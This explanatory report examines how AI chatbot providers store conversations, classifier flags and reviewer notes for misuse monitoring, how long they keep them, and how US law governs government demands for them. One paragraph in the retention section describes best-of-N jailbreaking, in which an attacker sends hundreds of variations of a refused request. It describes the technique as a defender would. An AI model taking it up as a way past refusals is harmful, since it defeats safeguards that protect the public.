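# Safety Monitoring Logs of AI Conversations as a Target for Government Surveillance

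## What AI companies record to detect misuse, and why investigators want it

Companies that run AI chatbots store what people type into them and scan it for signs of fraud, violence, child abuse and other harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both do this, using software first and then human reviewers. Misuse monitoring is the automated and human checking of conversations for breaches of a provider's rules or signs of serious harm. A monitoring log is any record a company keeps for that checking, from the conversation itself to a reviewer's notes on it.

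AI companies keep these logs to detect misuse, but police, prosecutors, intelligence agencies and foreign governments can demand them for other purposes. The archives are large and often intimate. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million and noted that people often treat the chatbot as a therapist or a friend. How much a government can learn from the logs depends first on what the company recorded.

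### One conversation, step by step

Suppose someone with a personal account asks a chatbot how long a certain poison stays detectable in the blood. The user may be writing a crime novel or may intend to poison someone, and the company can judge only from the text.

When a user sends a chatbot a message, it travels to the company's servers, where the model runs. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* contrasts chatbots with Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that even its operator cannot read them. Chatbots have no equivalent, because the company has to see the question to answer it. The first record is therefore the full text of the prompt and the response, stored under the user's account with details such as the time and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). The user can read this text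 in the chat history, and company employees with the right access can read it too. On a work account, the employer may also be able to read it. Anthropic, for example, gives some corporate administrators tools for viewing chats and files. On a personal ChatGPT account, the text stays until the user deletes it, with important exceptions discussed later.

A classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, then examines the text and labels it as harmless or as a particular kind of breach. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of Claude models, some of them specially trained, that look for particular types of violation in real time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) lists classifiers and reasoning models alongside two cruder tools, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with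 the fingerprints of known illegal images. It produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearinghouse for such reports between January and June 2026.

A classifier typically outputs a category and a score, which form a new record separate from the prompt. Unlike the prompt, which the user wrote, the score is a judgement about the user made by the company's software, possibly before any person has read the conversation. The score may also affect how the company treats the user later. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic statement, describes tracking metrics on users who break the company's rules and triggering automatic action at set thresholds, which implies some kind of running tally for each account.

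If the poison question scores high enough, the system flags the conversation as a likely breach or a sign of danger. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, names reports from users and other outsiders as a second source of flags. Stored flags work as an index, because anyone who can query them can pull up the accounts that set off a given category without searching the conversations themselves.

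OpenAI's trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation "in context", so they are likely to see more than the message that was flagged. A limited subset of higher-risk cases goes on to a further stage of review, and OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. Each reviewer can add a decision and the reasons for it to the file. If a reviewer sees that a question about poison was for a detective story and closes the case, the innocent user still has a record of being suspected of poisoning until the company deletes it.

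If the reviewer decides otherwise, the company may warn the user, suspend the account or close it. A banned user can appeal, which adds the user's own explanation to the record. A ban can also mean that other records are kept longer, since OpenAI says that it may keep deleted chats when it has banned the account. The rarest outcome is a report to the police, which OpenAI makes when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company's deletion rules don't apply to the copy of the conversation that the police then hold.

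### Eleven million bans

Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about one appeal in ten succeeded.

That success rate is new. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, about 3%. The number of bans has grown about tenfold since the second half of 2024, when Anthropic reported 1.1 million. These changes may mean that the company is monitoring far more aggressively and making more mistakes, but the figures can't establish that, because the reports count different kinds of bans. The 2024 report described bans for breaches of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 report adds breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people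 may use the service. A company can ban an account for logging in from an unsupported country without reading any of the user's conversations. Anthropic does not divide the 11.4 million bans by cause, so outsiders can't tell how many were based on the content of a conversation.

The figures also don't show how many conversations human reviewers read. The number could be far below 11.4 million, if software issued most of the bans, or it could be higher, because reviewers also read conversations and then take no action against the account. The 42,000 reversals are a poor guide to the error rate because they cover only people who appealed. Someone who opened fifty accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal, and a wrongly banned user may switch to a competitor instead.

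### Readers who are not looking for misuse

The human review that has drawn the most attention in 2026 had a different purpose, which was to improve OpenAI's models. Working from leaked documents, Cox reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, who go through users' actual chats and grade the answers ChatGPT gave. Inside the company, the work is called Project Lily. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says that it tries to remove personal information first, but concedes that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, added that reviewers can see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Anthropic also has people review chats from users who have opted in, after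 removing account identifiers. Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats.

The same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, asking to sue on behalf of everyone in their position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of chats without users' consent. The figure of millions comes from the plaintiffs. When Cox's outlet asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats, the company did not answer until after publication, and then pointed to a help page.

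The contractors' copies are probably less of a concern for government surveillance than the records from misuse monitoring. Contractors who rate replies don't need to know who wrote the prompt. Misuse reviewers do need to know which account to ban or which person to report to the police, so their records are tied to an identity by design.

### What the archive holds

US law divides this material into content (what was said in a conversation) and non-content data (everything else, such as the user's name, payment details, IP address and login times). The government generally needs stronger legal authority to get content.

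| Record | What it may include | Which side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Prompts and responses, including deleted chats that the company still holds | Content |
| Uploaded files | Photographs, medical letters, contracts, audio | Content |
| Saved memories | Facts about the user that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next | Content, in all likelihood |
| Account and payment data | Name, email address, card details, IP address, login times | Non-content |
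| Flags and risk scores | Category of suspected breach, level of concern, date | Arguable |
| Reviewers' notes | Decision, reasons, passages from the chat | Content where they quote or describe the chat |
| Material an agent has handled | Emails, web pages, screenshots, passwords | Mostly content, much of it other people's |

It is hard to say whether flags count as content, because nobody typed them. However, the federal definition of content covers any information about the substance or meaning of a communication, which arguably includes a label such as "violence, high risk".

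The last row of the table, on AI agents, is growing fastest in scope. An agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by sorting an inbox or booking a flight. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a body that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. At that discussion, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that a tool connected to someone's email, workplace messages or browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and that users do not always know how much the tool can access. Company records can therefore include messages from people who have never used a chatbot but have written to someone who does.

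Three legal instruments come up often below. A subpoena is a written demand for records or testimony that a prosecutor, a government agency or a party to a lawsuit can usually issue without a judge's prior approval. A court order, in this setting, is a judge's command to hand over records, which the government can obtain by showing specific facts that make the records relevant to an investigation. A warrant is a judge's permission to search for and seize evidence, and it requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Companies sort the demands they receive along similar lines. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, for example, counts content, non-content and emergency requests separately.

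### Why a chat log can reveal more than a search history

Investigators have used search histories for years, but these are mostly fragments whose meaning is open to argument. A chat log tends to include the question, the user's reason for asking it and the follow-up.

A Michigan lawsuit, which Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reported for The Washington Post in August in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, shows the difference. A tire salesman sued by his former employer asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted a year before. A search engine might have recorded that question, which would have proved little. He then asked whether Yahoo would be unable to retrieve the email even under a court-ordered subpoena. The employer argued that the exchange, which took place after the case began, pointed to evidence tampering. In August 2026, the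 judge awarded the employer attorneys' fees for the extra work the salesman's conduct had caused.

In Missouri, police suspected a university student of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot. His phone held messages to ChatGPT from 3:47 on the night of the damage, in which he described smashing up several cars and asked, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. The third case involved no wrongdoing by the user. A teenager identified as R.K.C. had sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. Defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the court record, including one in which he asked it to explain something his father had said to him.

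Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the reporters that with a chat log "There's no guessing at what your thought process is". This overstates the case a little, because people also use chatbots to write fiction and to try out ideas they would never act on. A novelist's questions about poison would look damning if a prosecutor read them without the novel. But Price is right that people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. When Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot anyway, and over a third had discussed their finances.

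The court cases are better evidence of how useful chat logs are than of how often police get them from companies. The Post's review found 12 cases in two years that cited chatbot logs, and in many of them the transcript came from the user's own device. The Missouri student had agreed to let officers search his phone, and the salesman's lawyer had volunteered a search of his client's devices. Only a handful of the cases began with an AI company reporting a user. Twelve is surely an undercount, since police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect in court. For now, suspects' own devices seem to be the more common source, and company records matter most when the device is locked, wiped or held by someone police have not yet identified.

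### Kept for one purpose, open to others

A company's promise that only its safety staff will read a monitoring log does not bind a prosecutor with a warrant. A judge who considers the warrant asks whether the records are likely to contain evidence of a crime, and that crime need not relate to the company's reason for keeping them. Reviewers might preserve a conversation because it looked like a threat of violence, and investigators might later demand it for a fraud case, an immigration matter, or any other purpose the law allows.

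Collecting less would reduce the exposure, but companies are under pressure to monitor more closely. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that the company was able to stop dangerous conversations and "flag messages for human review" but did not. A company that acts on this lesson will scan more conversations and have people read more of them, and both steps create more records. In the Global Network Initiative discussion, O'Shaughnessy pointed out that governments can get only what a company has collected and kept in a form that it can link to a particular user. The company settles most of this when it decides how long to keep each record, long before any demand arrives.

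## How long conversations and safety flags are kept

A retention window is the time a provider keeps a record before deleting it. Each company sets several, and the shortest do not always apply to the records users would expect.

### The published schedules

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, last revised in November 2026, gives the rules for ChatGPT. Anthropic has separate pages for personal accounts (*How long do you store my data?*) and business customers (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers personal accounts. The business row below also draws on OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and Google's privacy guide for its workplace customers. The API in that row is the interface that other companies' software uses to send prompts to a model.

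| Record | OpenAI (November 2026; business terms 2025) | Anthropic (late 2026) | Google Gemini (May 2026; business terms late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions for rule-breaking and legal duties | Up to 3 years for copies that human reviewers have read |
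| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| Chats allowed for training | No period given for copies separated from the account | Up to 5 years, without identifying details | Up to 3 years for copies that human reviewers have read |
| Flagged chats | No period given | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years after human review; longer where security or abuse prevention requires |
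| Business accounts | Administrators decide on Enterprise and Edu plans; 30 days for API logs | Until deletion in the chat products; 30 days for the API | Administrators decide, with options from 3 months to no limit; 72 hours when history is off |

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic erase it after a set period, but Google keeps any copies that reviewers have read. Google disconnects those copies from the user's account before review, which makes it harder for police to link them to a suspect, although a chat that mentions an employer and a street may still identify its writer. A temporary chat disappears from the user's history immediately, but OpenAI may keep a copy ten times as long as Google does.

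Anthropic looks the strictest on flagged chats mainly because it specifies how long it keeps them. OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats longer for security reasons but doesn't say how much longer, so it could keep them for less time than Anthropic's two years or for much longer.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

The main safety argument for keeping conversations after a company's classifiers have scored them is that some misuse can be detected only by looking at several requests together.

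Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its maker has trained it to refuse. In the best-of-N version, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a request the model has refused, hoping that one will work. Any one of them may look like a clumsy question from an ordinary user. They are plainly an attack when viewed together, which is possible only if the company has kept the earlier ones.

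A state-sponsored spy or an extortion gang can also split a larger operation into ordinary-looking requests, such as one for a script to list files and one for a polite email to an IT department, and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic says it can detect such campaigns only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

This is a good argument for keeping text for about as long as an attack lasts, but a weaker one for any particular retention period. If an attacker spread the work over two months, a 30-day window would miss part of it. The argument also does little to justify keeping safety scores for seven years. A company might want old scores to recognise a repeat offender, but Anthropic doesn't explain the seven-year figure in its schedule.

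### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Some business customers had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses after processing them, with narrow exceptions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models.

The rule began with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anyone who used either model had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Nothing changed for personal accounts, since Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, whether they bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. On the Amazon and Google services, the stored data stayed with the cloud company.

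By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter or suppress. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required keeping it. Anthropic's retention schedule for business customers allows it to keep flagged text for two years, so a mistaken flag could presumably cause it to keep a conversation that long even if the customer had zero-day retention.

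Those controls deal with curious employees, and to some extent with careless ones, but not with warrants.

Forrester, a research firm, warned its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that using a Mythos-class model would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. Customers could keep the old terms only by staying on an older model, while competitors with laxer obligations could use the best one. The problem was worst for organisations whose regulators or clients restrict where data may be stored. A hospital that had approved a tool on the understanding that no data was kept would have to start its review again.

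Forrester also noted that the 30-day window lined up with a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release, and concluded that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. The connection looks weak because the order, as Forrester describes it, set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models, not customers' prompts.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some customers. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, the newest of them Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and now describes the period as "at least 30 days". It also temporarily offers eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models, until they can move to a system in which they hold the monitoring data themselves. The offer is for a customer's own internal applications, although some products built on Claude may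 extend it to their business users. That restriction makes sense if the danger comes mostly from unidentified users, since a bank knows which employee typed a prompt, while a public app often doesn't know who its users are. Classifiers still check each of these customers' requests as it arrives, but Anthropic gives up the ability to review them later.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and its classifiers flag 0.1% of them, or 10,000. It keeps all text for 30 days, flagged text for two years, and the safety scores on flagged conversations for seven years, and it deletes nothing early.

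At any moment, the 30-day window covers 300 million conversations. The two-year rule covers 7.3 million flagged conversations (10,000 a day for 730 days), and the seven-year rule covers about 25.6 million sets of scores (10,000 a day for 2,555 days).

The big number is the least durable. An investigator who asks about a day three years ago will find nothing about the 9.99 million conversations that raised no alarm. The provider will still have 10,000 sets of scores from that day, and no text to go with them. Across the whole archive, about 18.3 million sets of scores have outlived the conversations that produced them. If a novelist's question about poison earned a high score for violence in 2026, the score could still be there in 2032, when nobody could reread the chat and see that it was about chapter nine. (On a personal account the text might survive in the user's own history, if the user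 had never deleted it.)

The rarer real danger is, the more of these records concern harmless people. If 100 of the 10,000 daily flags are correct (another invented figure), then 99% are false alarms, and the seven-year store contains about 25.3 million of them. Even a very good classifier can produce this result when almost everyone it examines is innocent. Anthropic's schedule bases the longer retention periods on the automated flag and lists no shorter period for a chat that a reviewer later clears. Deleting the score when a reviewer closes the case would be an improvement, though the company would lose some ability to notice a person who repeatedly comes close to breaking the rules.

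### Ninety days on request

All these windows have an exception for legal duties. A legal hold is a duty to keep records that the company would otherwise delete, and either a court or an authorised government request can impose one. (Some countries also have laws that require companies to keep certain logs.)

The simplest way for a US agency to make a provider keep data is a preservation request under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f). This provision is part of the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that limits when providers may disclose stored communications and sets the legal process the government needs to compel disclosure. The provider must preserve what it has on an account for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process, and the agency can renew the request for another 90 days. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval to send the request, and the provider discloses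 nothing until it receives the warrant or other process.

If a provider erases deleted chats within 30 days, police have a month after the deletion to notice a suspect and send a preservation request. For example, if a user deletes a chat on 1 March, the provider is due to erase its copy by 31 March. A request that arrives on 20 March requires the provider to keep the copy until 18 June, and a renewal extends this to mid-September. A request that arrives on 5 April is too late, unless the chat was flagged and is already on a longer retention schedule.

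In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts and two demands for content covering eight accounts. Agencies seem to request preservation of more accounts than they go on to read, though these numbers are very small. This is to be expected, since preservation is much easier to request than content.

### The New York Times orders

A preservation request covers particular accounts, but in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the conversations of most ChatGPT users for a lawsuit that did not involve them.

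The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and users' conversations are the natural place to look for proof. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the litigation, denied a request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later OpenAI still had not said that it would do this without a court order. In her *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, Wang directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had asked it to erase or that privacy laws might require it to erase.

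The hold applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to API customers without ZDR. It excluded Enterprise and Edu customers. It also excluded ZDR customers, because OpenAI had stored none of their data.

According to a further *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the few it had destroyed hardly mattered. The publishers replied that the deleted volume was significant. Users learned in June that OpenAI was keeping conversations they had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quoted one user whose complaint drew more than a million views. On 26 June, Law360 reported, a district judge left the preservation order in place.

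OpenAI's ongoing obligation under the preservation order lasted until 26 September 2025. The two sides agreed to end it in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang's court entered on 9 October. OpenAI could go back to deleting new data on its normal schedule, except for accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them small news sites. It could also delete the data it had saved from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It had to keep the rest of the saved data, and the agreement set no end date for this.

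OpenAI said that month that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining material, from April to September 2025, and that the company could use it only to meet legal obligations. That rules out training a model on the material but would still allow OpenAI to answer a valid warrant for a named user's chats, because a warrant is also a legal obligation. Police may therefore still be able to obtain a copy of a conversation that someone deleted in June 2025, even though the hold was not intended for police use.

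#### From keeping to handing over

The publishers also wanted to read the chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step while keeping the right to seek more. OpenAI then resisted producing the full sample, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, on the publishers' own account, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the chats might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

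Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025, and in December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused because OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had removed identifying details from the logs and they were covered by a protective order, which restricts the use of evidence. The district court upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

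Removing the identifying details was harder than the rulings suggest. OpenAI's first version, delivered in December, had more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. Chats are full of names, places and circumstances that might identify someone, and software that removes them all will also remove much of the evidence.

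In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described them as anonymous and recently discovered. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

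Whether OpenAI obeyed the 2025 hold is in dispute. In July 2026 the publishers, or News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May order, and that more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI handed it over, so the company had to substitute others. If they are right, the hold that alarmed users preserved less than anyone outside the company knew. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied in August that the motion rested on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events.

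According to the News Plaintiffs' motion, OpenAI keeps the logs in searchable "30-day tables" and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. An OpenAI engineer swore that searching the compressed archive for particular text would require a costly custom system, but the publishers say the company already had search tools and had used them. Whether such searches are costly matters beyond copyright, since a government that wants to search an archive will hear the same objection.

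On 4 September 2026 both sides asked for judgment without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on that sample because of the deletions. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* described the sanctions motion as still pending in September. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims on 2 November.

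## Legal demands for a known user's conversations

The publishers in the copyright litigation had to accept conversations without names, but a detective with a suspect wants everything that person typed. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) governs how the government can get these conversations. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, overrides the act where the two conflict. A user may also argue that some chats are privileged, which would keep them out of evidence even if the government obtained them lawfully.

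### Subpoena, court order, warrant

The SCA's rules on compelled disclosure, at 18 U.S.C. 2703, demand stronger proof for more revealing records.

| Instrument | What the government must show | What it reaches in a chatbot account |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, length and type of service, means of payment |
| Court order under 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records, such as the date and length of each conversation |
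| Warrant | Probable cause | Prompts, responses, uploaded files and everything above |

Suppose the user who asked how long a poison stays detectable has since lost a relative. A detective could use a subpoena to learn that he pays for the account and logged in from home on the night of the death. A 2703(d) order might show that he opened eleven conversations that night and none in the week before. She would need a warrant to read any of them, and the pattern of logins could help her get one.

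It is unsettled whether flags and risk scores count as content. If they do, the detective needs a warrant for them, but if they are only the company's business records about an account, a 2703(d) order might be enough. She could then learn how the software had classified the conversation before she had grounds to read it.

The text of the act protects content less than the table suggests. Congress wrote it in 1986, when a message left on a server for six months seemed abandoned. The act requires a warrant only for content that a communications provider has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content that customers have placed with a remote computing service, the government can use a subpoena or a 2703(d) order if it notifies the user, and it can delay the notice.

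In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit refused to accept this. Investigators had used a subpoena and a 2703(d) order to get about 27,000 emails belonging to Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. The court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider, and that the SCA is unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government take content without a warrant. (Warshak gained little, because the court let prosecutors use the emails on the ground that the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith.)

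The decision binds federal courts in only four states, but large technology companies now generally insist on a warrant for content wherever in the US the demand comes from. OpenAI (2026) promises this, except in emergencies, in a policy that took effect on 1 January. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is less clear. Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", without committing to require a warrant for prompts.

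### Does a 1986 statute cover a chatbot?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) protects content held by two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email provider does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud storage company does. A chatbot provider resembles both but doesn't clearly fit either definition.

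Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance-law specialists whom Pfefferkorn quotes, argue from the act's legislative history that a prompt to a machine is a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". Pfefferkorn adds that for over 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though the server is a computer. Courts have disagreed more about which parts of that traffic are content, but they have counted search queries and text typed into forms. By this reasoning, the model's answer is also content, because it conveys the substance of the exchange.

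This brings the prompt under the statute, but the company may not be covered. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of provider, even though passengers sent it their details through its website. OpenAI could respond that its product is conversation, while JetBlue sold flights. A judge who read the definition strictly might still require a communication service to carry messages to somebody else.

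"Remote computing service" looks like the better fit, because the company processes what the user sends. But the act's provision on content held by such a service covers material only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. A company that uses personal chats to train its next model arguably fails this condition. One that only scans for abuse has a better case, since it can describe the scanning as part of running the service. Business customers whose contracts rule out training would have a stronger claim to coverage than people with personal accounts.

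Most specialists still expect the act to apply. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the panellists agreed that many chatbot companies are probably both kinds of provider. But they conceded that a court could disagree because the act's definitions are technical and outdated.

Federal investigators have acted as though it applies. When a Homeland Security agent sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records in 2025, the affidavit cited the provisions for both kinds of service without choosing between them. The FBI also served a warrant on xAI to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok. Pfefferkorn treats the affidavit as close to a concession by the government, but admits that the agent may have pasted in the wording he used for email accounts.

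Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that OpenAI also invoked the act, with less success, to keep under seal the chats of a teenager who carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. The victims, their families and the provincial government had sued OpenAI. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the company's request and ordered the logs released with narrow redactions. That dispute concerned public access to court records, so it is poor evidence of what police need to obtain a chat.

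If a court held that the SCA did not cover chatbots, a prosecutor could try to get the conversations themselves with an ordinary grand jury subpoena, and the user would have to rely on the Constitution. The Constitution matters even if the SCA applies, because the SCA does not keep evidence out of a trial when investigators violate the act to get it.

### From bank records to location histories

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and it normally needs a warrant to search for evidence. The main obstacle for chatbot users claiming this protection is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

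The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no protected interest in his bank's copies of his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Applied literally to ChatGPT, the doctrine would leave a user with no protected interest in his conversations, because he sent his words to OpenAI.

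The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine literally in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had used a 2703(d) order to get records of the cell towers to which a robbery suspect's phone had connected. The Court held that they needed a warrant for seven days or more of such records. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than cheques or phone numbers, and that the suspect had not really shared them, because a phone produces them automatically and modern life is barely possible without one.

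Lower courts then disagreed for years about how broadly this applied. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended it considerably in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones that had been nearby, including two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had volunteered it by turning on the optional Location History feature.

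Six justices disagreed. Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that the police had conducted a search, however short the period was. She found that both of *Carpenter*'s reasons applied at least as strongly. On the second reason, she wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and that nearly everything on a smartphone requires the user to opt in to something.

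The opinion is most useful to chatbot users where it discusses whose records these were. Phone customers never look at cell-tower data, but Google's users consulted Location History as a "personal journal" and could edit it. Kagan compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. A saved chat history fits this description well, since its owner rereads it, resumes old conversations and deletes embarrassing ones.

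Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would have reached the result through property law. He noted that Google's terms called the data "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it, and concluded that it was one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects.

In dissent, Samuel Alito wrote that Chatrie gave Google his location in return for a service, that Google used it to sell advertising, and that its terms warned him it might share the data with the police. Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, accepted *Carpenter* but saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed. Clarence Thomas joined Alito's dissent only on the point that the Court should not have taken the case.

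#### What *Chatrie* leaves undecided

*Chatrie* is a location case, and the opinion never mentions chatbots. It does not overrule *Miller*, and it leaves the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether the evidence is admissible because officers acted in good faith. Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for a Google search history, and answered that such records still "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine". No other justice joined that passage, but the majority did not contradict it. The majority's reasoning relies heavily on how people use phones, so a government lawyer could argue that a prompt typed on a laptop has less protection, though that would be a strange result.

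For this reason, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defence lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone. It recommends using *Warshak* to establish that a prompt is protected content, and *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user voluntarily disclosed it.

That seems the right way to put the argument, because chats fit awkwardly under *Carpenter*'s two tests alone. A chat is more revealing than a location record, since it may contain the user's reasons as well as his actions. But the user also shares it more deliberately, because a phone logs its location automatically, whereas a user chooses to tell ChatGPT about a failing marriage. Email is just as deliberate, however, and both *Warshak* and Kagan's list of private materials treat it as protected. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found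 no federal decision on the point as of May.

### Does announced monitoring weaken the user's claim?

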